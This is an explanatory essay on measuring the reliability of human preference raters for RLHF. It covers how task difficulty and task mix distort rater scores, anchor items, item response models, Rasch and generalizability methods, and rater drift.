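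MultiPref would be a good basis for a test if its raters would return. Having each of the 227 raters repeat twenty comparisons, to measure their consistency, would add about 4,500 labels to the existing 42,000. Since each comparison already has four labels, a developer could train one model on the label from the most consistent of the four raters and another on a label chosen at random. If the developer dropped the same comparisons as ties from both sets, the two models would learn from the same pairs, so no gain could come from removing close ones. People would then compare the two models' answers. If they had no preference, the developer would do better to spend the money for repeats on labels for new pairs.

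## What happens to rater scores when the task mix changes

A rater's score comes from items they have already judged, but a developer uses it to decide who should judge the next batch. That batch may cover other subjects or contain responses that are closer in quality. This change can happen without anyone planning it, because a developer who trains a better model will usually ask raters to compare its answers next, and those answers will probably contain fewer obvious mistakes.

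A rater's score falls when the responses become closer in quality, even though the rater is as good as before. It also falls when the work moves to a subject the rater doesn't know, but in that case the rater is worse at the work. The developer should act only on the second kind of drop, but can't tell the two apart from a single overall score.

### The ratio belongs to a rater and a set of items

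Suppose a rater's score for a response is *a* times the response's quality, plus a random error. The rater's sensitivity, *a*, is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one point. Let σ² be the variance of the rater's errors, V the variance of quality among the responses, and *r* the number of times the rater scores each response.

As before, the expected CWS ratio is about 1 plus *r* times the stable variance in the rater's scores divided by the random variance. Here the stable variance is a²V, so:

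CWS ratio ≈ 1 + r × a²V / σ²

The rater determines *a* and σ², but the developer determines V by choosing the items. If a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and an error variance of 25 scores everything twice, the ratio is about 33 when the items' quality has a variance of 400. It falls to about 3 when that variance is 25, even though the rater hasn't changed. Similarly, a thermometer with random errors of about one degree looks excellent when tested on tubs of water between 10 and 90 degrees, and poor on tubs between 20 and 22.

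Raters' ratios remain comparable if everyone judges the same items. A second rater with an error variance of 50 would score about 17 on the varied items and 2 on the similar ones, lower than the first rater on both. But if the better rater judges the similar items and the worse rater judges the varied ones, the worse rater scores higher, 17 to 3.

Choices between two responses behave the same way. A rater with a slope of 1 picks the better response 88 percent of the time when the quality gap is 2, which gives a repeat agreement of 79 percent. When the gap shrinks to 0.5, the same rater picks the better response 62 percent of the time and has a repeat agreement of 53 percent, barely above chance. To reach 79 percent again on the closer pairs, the rater would need a slope of 4.

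### How a better rater can get a lower score

An uneven task mix can reverse the order of two raters. If Rater Y has higher repeat agreement than Rater X on both easy and hard pairs but receives mostly hard ones, Y's overall repeat agreement can still be lower than X's.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Share of pairs that are hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 90% | 60% | 20% | 84% |
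| Rater Y | 94% | 66% | 80% | 72% |

A developer with a cut-off at 75 percent would dismiss Y and keep X. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It disappears if we weight both raters' results by the same task mix. With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, Y would score 80 percent and X 75.

The reversal is a danger because sensible developers send difficult items to their best raters. *Cheems*, for example, assigned prompts according to expertise and past performance. A rater who does well under such a system gets harder items, scores lower on them, and may then stop receiving them.

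Assigning pairs at random mostly prevents this, provided each rater judges enough of them. If half of all pairs are hard, chance variation in the share of hard pairs X receives would typically move X's overall score by about 3 points over 20 pairs, but by only half a point over 1,000. The drawback is that legal questions can no longer be reserved for the lawyers.

### How much real ratios vary

Weiss and colleagues published separate CWS ratios for two students in their arithmetic experiment. Student G was one of the most successful students, and Student E was one of the least successful.

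| Problem type | Student G | Student E |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit + 2-digit | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| 2-digit + 3-digit | 41.1 | 1.0 |
| 3-digit + 3-digit | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| 2-digit × 2-digit | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 2-digit × 3-digit | 18.9 | 1.2 |
| 3-digit × 3-digit | 15.6 | 1.0 |

G's highest ratio is 13 times its lowest. With 64 problems answered twice, chance alone would usually change a ratio by a factor of at most about 1.6 in either direction, so most of this variation is real. On the problems where G did worst, G and E are too close to separate reliably, so a developer who tested them only on those problems could easily have rated them as equal.

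The ratios don't always follow difficulty. Multiplying two 2-digit numbers should be the easiest kind of multiplication, yet it gave G the lowest ratio. It was the first multiplication set, so G may still have been getting used to the task. Weiss and colleagues concede that the index poorly reflected the difficulty they had built in. A developer therefore can't correct a ratio just by knowing which items are supposed to be hard.

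Difficulty had a clearer effect in simulated air traffic control. Weiss and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, controllers' CWS ratios fell as researchers added aircraft. They count this in the index's favour, since people should perform worse when the job is harder. But it complicates comparisons between controllers, because one who moves to a busier sector will appear to have become less skilled.

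The best evidence from preference labelling is the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where repeat agreement was 73.9 percent for the 46 strong preferences and 58.6 percent for the 29 slight ones. Strong preferences made up 61 percent of the retest, and overall agreement was 68 percent. If they had made up 20 percent, overall agreement would have been about 62 percent. The sample is small, and a gap this wide between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six.

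Even the 68 percent depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They used an AI model to screen 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 in which personal information made the most difference to the answer. People would probably have been less consistent on randomly chosen pairs.

### Better models and new subjects

If models keep improving, raters should see fewer pairs in which one response is plainly bad, so their agreement should fall. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) supports only part of this argument. Five people judged each turn of a conversation, and their agreement averaged 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for two baselines, one of them called "random", and about the same for all the other models. So some replies are much easier to judge than others, but the results show no steady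 decline in agreement from weaker models to stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which the same people judge pairs from successive generations of models.

The same study shows how much a judge's score can depend on the items. It compared one AI judge's ratings with the most common rating among five people. Agreement was 0.34 on items where only two of the five people had agreed, 0.38 where three or four had, and 0.63 where all five had. A developer who tested the judge only on unanimous items would expect almost twice the agreement it achieves on the most contested ones.

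Rater reliability also depends on the subject. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, reports that pooled labels from non-experts can be very reliable for general tasks such as sentiment analysis, but that legal texts often need experts who can apply specialised concepts consistently. A high score for judging the tone of film reviews is therefore poor evidence that someone can compare two summaries of a contract.

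*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) uses six collections of labels with known answers. Average rater accuracy ranged from 65.6 percent for photographs of lookalike animals to 94.9 percent for a set of everyday images. But another group of raters averaged 82.1 percent on images from the same everyday collection. Differences between the people or their working arrangements must explain much of that gap, so a developer can't attribute every low score to the items.

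### Do RGPO's scores allow for difficulty?

Huang and colleagues write that RGPO's reliability scores "account for the difficulty of comparison tasks". They argue that because RGPO estimates the true labels and the raters' confusion matrices together, it doesn't unfairly penalise a rater who labelled many ambiguous comparisons.

The equations give each rater one confusion matrix and have no term for the comparison, so they can't represent a rater whose error rates vary from one comparison to another. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that the underlying Dawid-Skene model assumes a rater behaves the same way on every item.

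Suppose two raters are equally good, each right on 95 percent of clear comparisons and 60 percent of ambiguous ones. The first receives 80 percent clear comparisons and the second 20 percent. Even if the method works out every true label correctly, it will give them accuracies of 88 and 67 percent. When they later judge the same comparison, the first rater's vote will change the odds by a factor of 7.3. Two votes from raters like the second would together change them by a factor of only 4.1, so the first rater would outvote two equally good raters.

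The method treats uncertain labels as fractions, so on an ambiguous comparison, disagreeing with the likely answer counts as only part of a mistake, and agreeing with it counts as only part of a correct answer. Raters therefore get middling scores on ambiguous comparisons, and a rater who mostly receives them gets a middling score overall. The size of the resulting error on MultiPref depends on how evenly its raters shared the ambiguous comparisons.

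### Specialised raters

Sometimes a rater's score changes because the rater knows one subject and not another. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) was among the first papers to study this in RLHF. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers who compared the movements of simulated machines. Each teacher was reliable in a different part of the task.

Sending each comparison to the most expert teacher, rather than a random one, raised the average reward on a walking task from 259 to 890. On a pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, but results varied so much across the five runs that this gain could be due to chance.

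Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. Choosing pairs of similar movements made this less likely and raised the walking score further, to 950, but it lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the system learns little from very similar pairs. Human raters could also lack the needed expertise when a prompt involves both tax law and medicine, since no one person may be able to judge the whole answer.

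The algorithm in the simulation knew how expert each teacher was on every comparison, which is a large advantage over real labelling. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can directly observe people's expertise. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) studied how to choose between teachers when each question has a cost, but went back to a single reliability value per teacher.

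*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a separate slope for each subject. A rater might have a slope of 2 for music questions and 0.3 for economics questions. When the quality gap is 1, that rater would pick the better response 88 percent of the time in music and 57 percent in economics, a difference that an overall score would not show.

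Their algorithm chooses the prompt, the responses and the rater together to make the reward model's estimates as precise as possible. In this model, a good rater's answer to an easy pair adds little information because it is almost certain in advance. With a slope of 4 and a gap of 2, the rater picks the better response 99.97 percent of the time. An efficient developer would therefore give that rater close pairs, and the rater's repeat agreement would fall for the same reason Rater Y's did.

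Liu, Shi and Sun's main theory assumes that the developer already knows every slope. A developer who doesn't know them must estimate them from earlier labels. With ten subjects, MultiPref's 227 raters would require 2,270 slopes, with only about 18 labels for each. The subjects may also be too broad, since a rater who knows jazz may know nothing about opera.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* takes a related approach, adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how likely a rater's answer is to match their true preferences. In a setting where people were likely to judge badly, this adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. The paper also mentions a proposal to ask raters only questions they can easily answer. Doing so would raise everyone's scores without making anyone a better rater, and would leave the developer with no labels for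 hard questions.

### Anchor items that everyone judges

The most direct remedy for an uneven mix is to give every rater the same set of items, known as anchors, and calculate scores only from those. The variance of quality, V, is then the same for everyone. RobotEQ's 20 repeated scenes are a small example of such a set.

Anchors can also put raters who never worked at the same time on the same scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The scale is anchored by 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each. To add nine AI models as raters, they fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, and estimated only how the new raters used the scale. A developer could place a newly hired rater on an old scale in the same way. But 70 items with 200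 annotations each would require at least 14,000 labels, a third as many as in all of MultiPref.

Anchors only work if they mean the same thing to both groups. In another analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol built separate scales from human and AI ratings, then aligned them using a single anchor question about a comment's sentiment. The two groups spaced the milder questions similarly, but the AI models reported dehumanisation, violence or genocide only in much more extreme comments than humans did. If the anchor had been the genocide question, the same AI models would have appeared too quick to report the milder offences.

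Anchors also become outdated. A set of pairs from an older model might have an average quality gap of 4. Raters with slopes of 1 and 2 would get 98 percent and almost 100 percent of those pairs right, so the test would barely separate them. If the current pairs have a gap of 0.5, the same raters will be right 62 and 73 percent of the time. A developer relying on the old anchors would conclude that the choice of rater hardly matters, even though it now matters a lot.

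Facts and instructions change too. A response that correctly named a country's president last year may be wrong today, and a developer may start to value caution more. A rater who adapts correctly will then look inconsistent with their earlier answers.

Raters also come to recognise anchors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that professional standards require test designers to protect their questions because exposure changes what the scores mean.

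A developer can replace a quarter of the anchors at a time and use the rest to link the old scale to the new one. But each replacement adds a little error, so comparisons between raters hired years apart will be less certain than comparisons between raters hired in the same month.

### Estimating how hard each item is

Giving everyone the same items takes time away from new ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, instead estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each person together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the formula is:

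P(rater is correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

A rater with an ability of 2 will be right 88 percent of the time on an item with a difficulty of 0, 50 percent of the time at a difficulty of 2, and 12 percent at a difficulty of 4. A rate of 12 percent could fit a pair in which the worse response looks better, but not an ambiguous pair, where even a weak rater should be right about half the time.

A model called GLAD handles ambiguous pairs better. It multiplies ability by the item's easiness, which is always positive:

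P(rater is correct) = σ(ability × easiness)

In GLAD, a very hard item has an easiness close to 0, and every rater's chance of labelling it correctly is close to 50 percent. The model is almost the same as the rater slope, with easiness in place of the quality gap. Unlike the RGPO scores, a rater's GLAD ability needn't fall when the rater receives more ambiguous pairs.

Most exam software needs an answer key to fit these models. Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether the models can be fitted without one. They used an alternating procedure much like Dawid and Skene's, then compared the results with those from the same models fitted with the key.

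Rater abilities matched well on five of the six collections. The exception was an image collection with three labels per item, the fewest of the six. Item difficulties matched less consistently, and the extra features of more complex models were even harder to estimate. The models produced the best labels on four of the six collections, though by small margins.

This result is more encouraging for developers who want to rank raters than for those who want to know which pairs are hard. All six collections had right answers, and the experiment didn't test whether the models correct for an uneven mix of tasks. Wullschleger and colleagues also warn that ability estimates may be biased against people with valid minority views.

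Suppose one team judges only legal questions and agrees 60 percent of the time, while another judges only recipes and agrees 95 percent of the time. The legal questions may be harder, or the legal team may be worse. No model can separate these two explanations unless some raters judge both kinds of item or some items go to both teams. The developer also needs to know who gave each label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that public datasets often leave out persistent rater identifiers.

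### Separating harsh raters from weak responses

When raters score responses instead of comparing them, an uneven mix can also make a fair rater look harsh. Someone who receives mostly weak responses will give mostly low scores. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by separating the influences on each score. For a rater choosing between one score and the next one up, such as 3 and 4, it is:

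log(P(higher score) / P(lower score)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The model has a quality for each response, a difficulty for each question or criterion, a severity for each rater, and a threshold for each step on the scale. Suppose quality is 2 and both difficulty and the threshold are 0.5. When choosing between 3 and 4, a rater with a severity of 0 will give the 4 in 73 percent of cases, and a rater with a severity of 1 will do so in 50 percent. If other raters also scored the same responses low, the model attributes the low scores to the quality of the responses.

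This corrects for harshness but not for inconsistency, which is half of what the CWS ratio measures. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) points out that the standard version assumes all raters are equally consistent. It builds on models that give each rater a separate discrimination value, which allows some raters' scores to follow quality more closely than others'.

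Their model also lets discrimination change during a session, as a rater learns the task or gets tired, and lets the previous item influence the next score. A decent answer may get a lower score if it follows a brilliant one. A developer who gives some raters easy items first and others hard items first could mistake these order effects for differences in skill. Including these effects means the model has many more unknowns to estimate. When the panel is small, Mignemi and colleagues recommend against estimating how raters in general vary.

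### How many kinds of task a test needs

Correcting for difficulty still leaves the question of whether a rater has a general skill worth scoring. Generalizability theory addresses this by dividing the variation in scores into parts. In its simplest form, applied to raters who all do the same *n* kinds of task, the reliability of their average scores is:

Reliability = general variance / (general variance + task-specific variance / n)

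General variance measures how much raters differ in their average performance over all tasks. Task-specific variance measures how much a rater's standing relative to other raters changes from task to task, and it also includes random error. Adding more items of one kind reduces only the random error. A developer who wants an overall score will therefore usually learn more from 20 pairs in each of ten subjects than from 200 pairs in one.

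The number of tasks needed for a reliable score can vary widely between measures. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026), a study of how students judge online information, estimates that four tasks per student would give a reliability of 0.70 for two of its measures. By the formula above, one task would give only about 0.37. A third measure would need about 22 tasks to reach 0.70, and the study could not establish that this measure reflects a general skill. If it doesn't, adding tasks won't produce a meaningful overall ranking.

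In writing assessments, two tasks can be enough to score students reliably. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.81 with two tasks and two human raters. That figure doesn't carry over to preference labelling, because it describes scores given to students rather than to raters. A developer could run the same analysis on preference raters. If raters' general ability varied very little, the developer could stop calculating overall scores and assign tasks to raters by subject instead.

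### Why finer scores need more labels

Scoring raters separately for each subject and level of difficulty would have prevented the mistake with Raters X and Y, but each score would then be based on fewer items. For example, splitting 100 items equally among five subjects widens the range around a CWS ratio of 10 from about 6.7–15 to about 4–25.

Differences between good raters are especially expensive to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that Y's 94 percent on easy pairs is better than X's 90, a developer would need about 700 repeated easy pairs from each rater. Detecting the difference between 66 and 60 percent on hard pairs would take about 1,000 repeated hard pairs from each. Few developers would pay for that, so they can use separate scores to identify a rater who is very bad at law, but not to tell which of two competent lawyers is slightly better.

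Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves a rater's score in one subject towards the rater's overall score, and moves it further when there is less evidence:

Pooled score = (n × subject score + k × overall score) / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of repeated items in the subject. The developer sets *k* larger the less a rater's agreement typically varies between subjects. Suppose *k* is 20 and a rater has an overall repeat agreement of 80 percent but only 50 percent on ten legal pairs. The pooled legal score is 70 percent, closer to the overall figure, because a low score on ten pairs could easily be bad luck. If the rater still had 50 percent after 100 legal pairs, the pooled score would be 55 percent.

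Pooling will unfairly give a lawyer who is excellent on legal questions but poor on everything else a mediocre legal score until they have rated enough legal items. The overall score also depends on the task mix, so the developer should calculate it from a standard mix before pooling. Otherwise, Y's hard assignments would lower Y's score in every subject.

### Scoring raters again over time

Tasks change, and so do raters, who learn, get bored or reinterpret the instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

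In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer. People who spend weeks reading distressing material might start to favour warmer, more comforting answers. If a whole team works under the same conditions, everyone may shift in the same direction. The raters would then continue to agree with each other, so ordinary checks could miss the drift. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling.

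If they are right, the timing of repeats matters even more than memory effects suggest. Suppose a rater picks the practical answer 90 percent of the time when rested and the comforting one 90 percent of the time when strained. The rater would make the same choice on 82 percent of repeats within one session. If the rater is strained on half of all days, at random, that would fall to 50 percent for repeats on different days. A developer should therefore spread some repeats over several weeks and record the working conditions.

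When a rater's score falls from one quarter to the next, anchors can help explain why. If the rater does as well as before on the anchors but worse on new items, the new items are probably harder or the subject less familiar. Comparing the rater with others on the same new items can show which, since harder items should lower everyone's scores. If the rater also does worse on the anchors, the rater has probably changed, unless the developer has changed the instructions or the anchors have gone out of date. The anchor results are only useful if the rater hasn't memorised the answers, so the developer needs some anchors that the rater hasn't seen recently.
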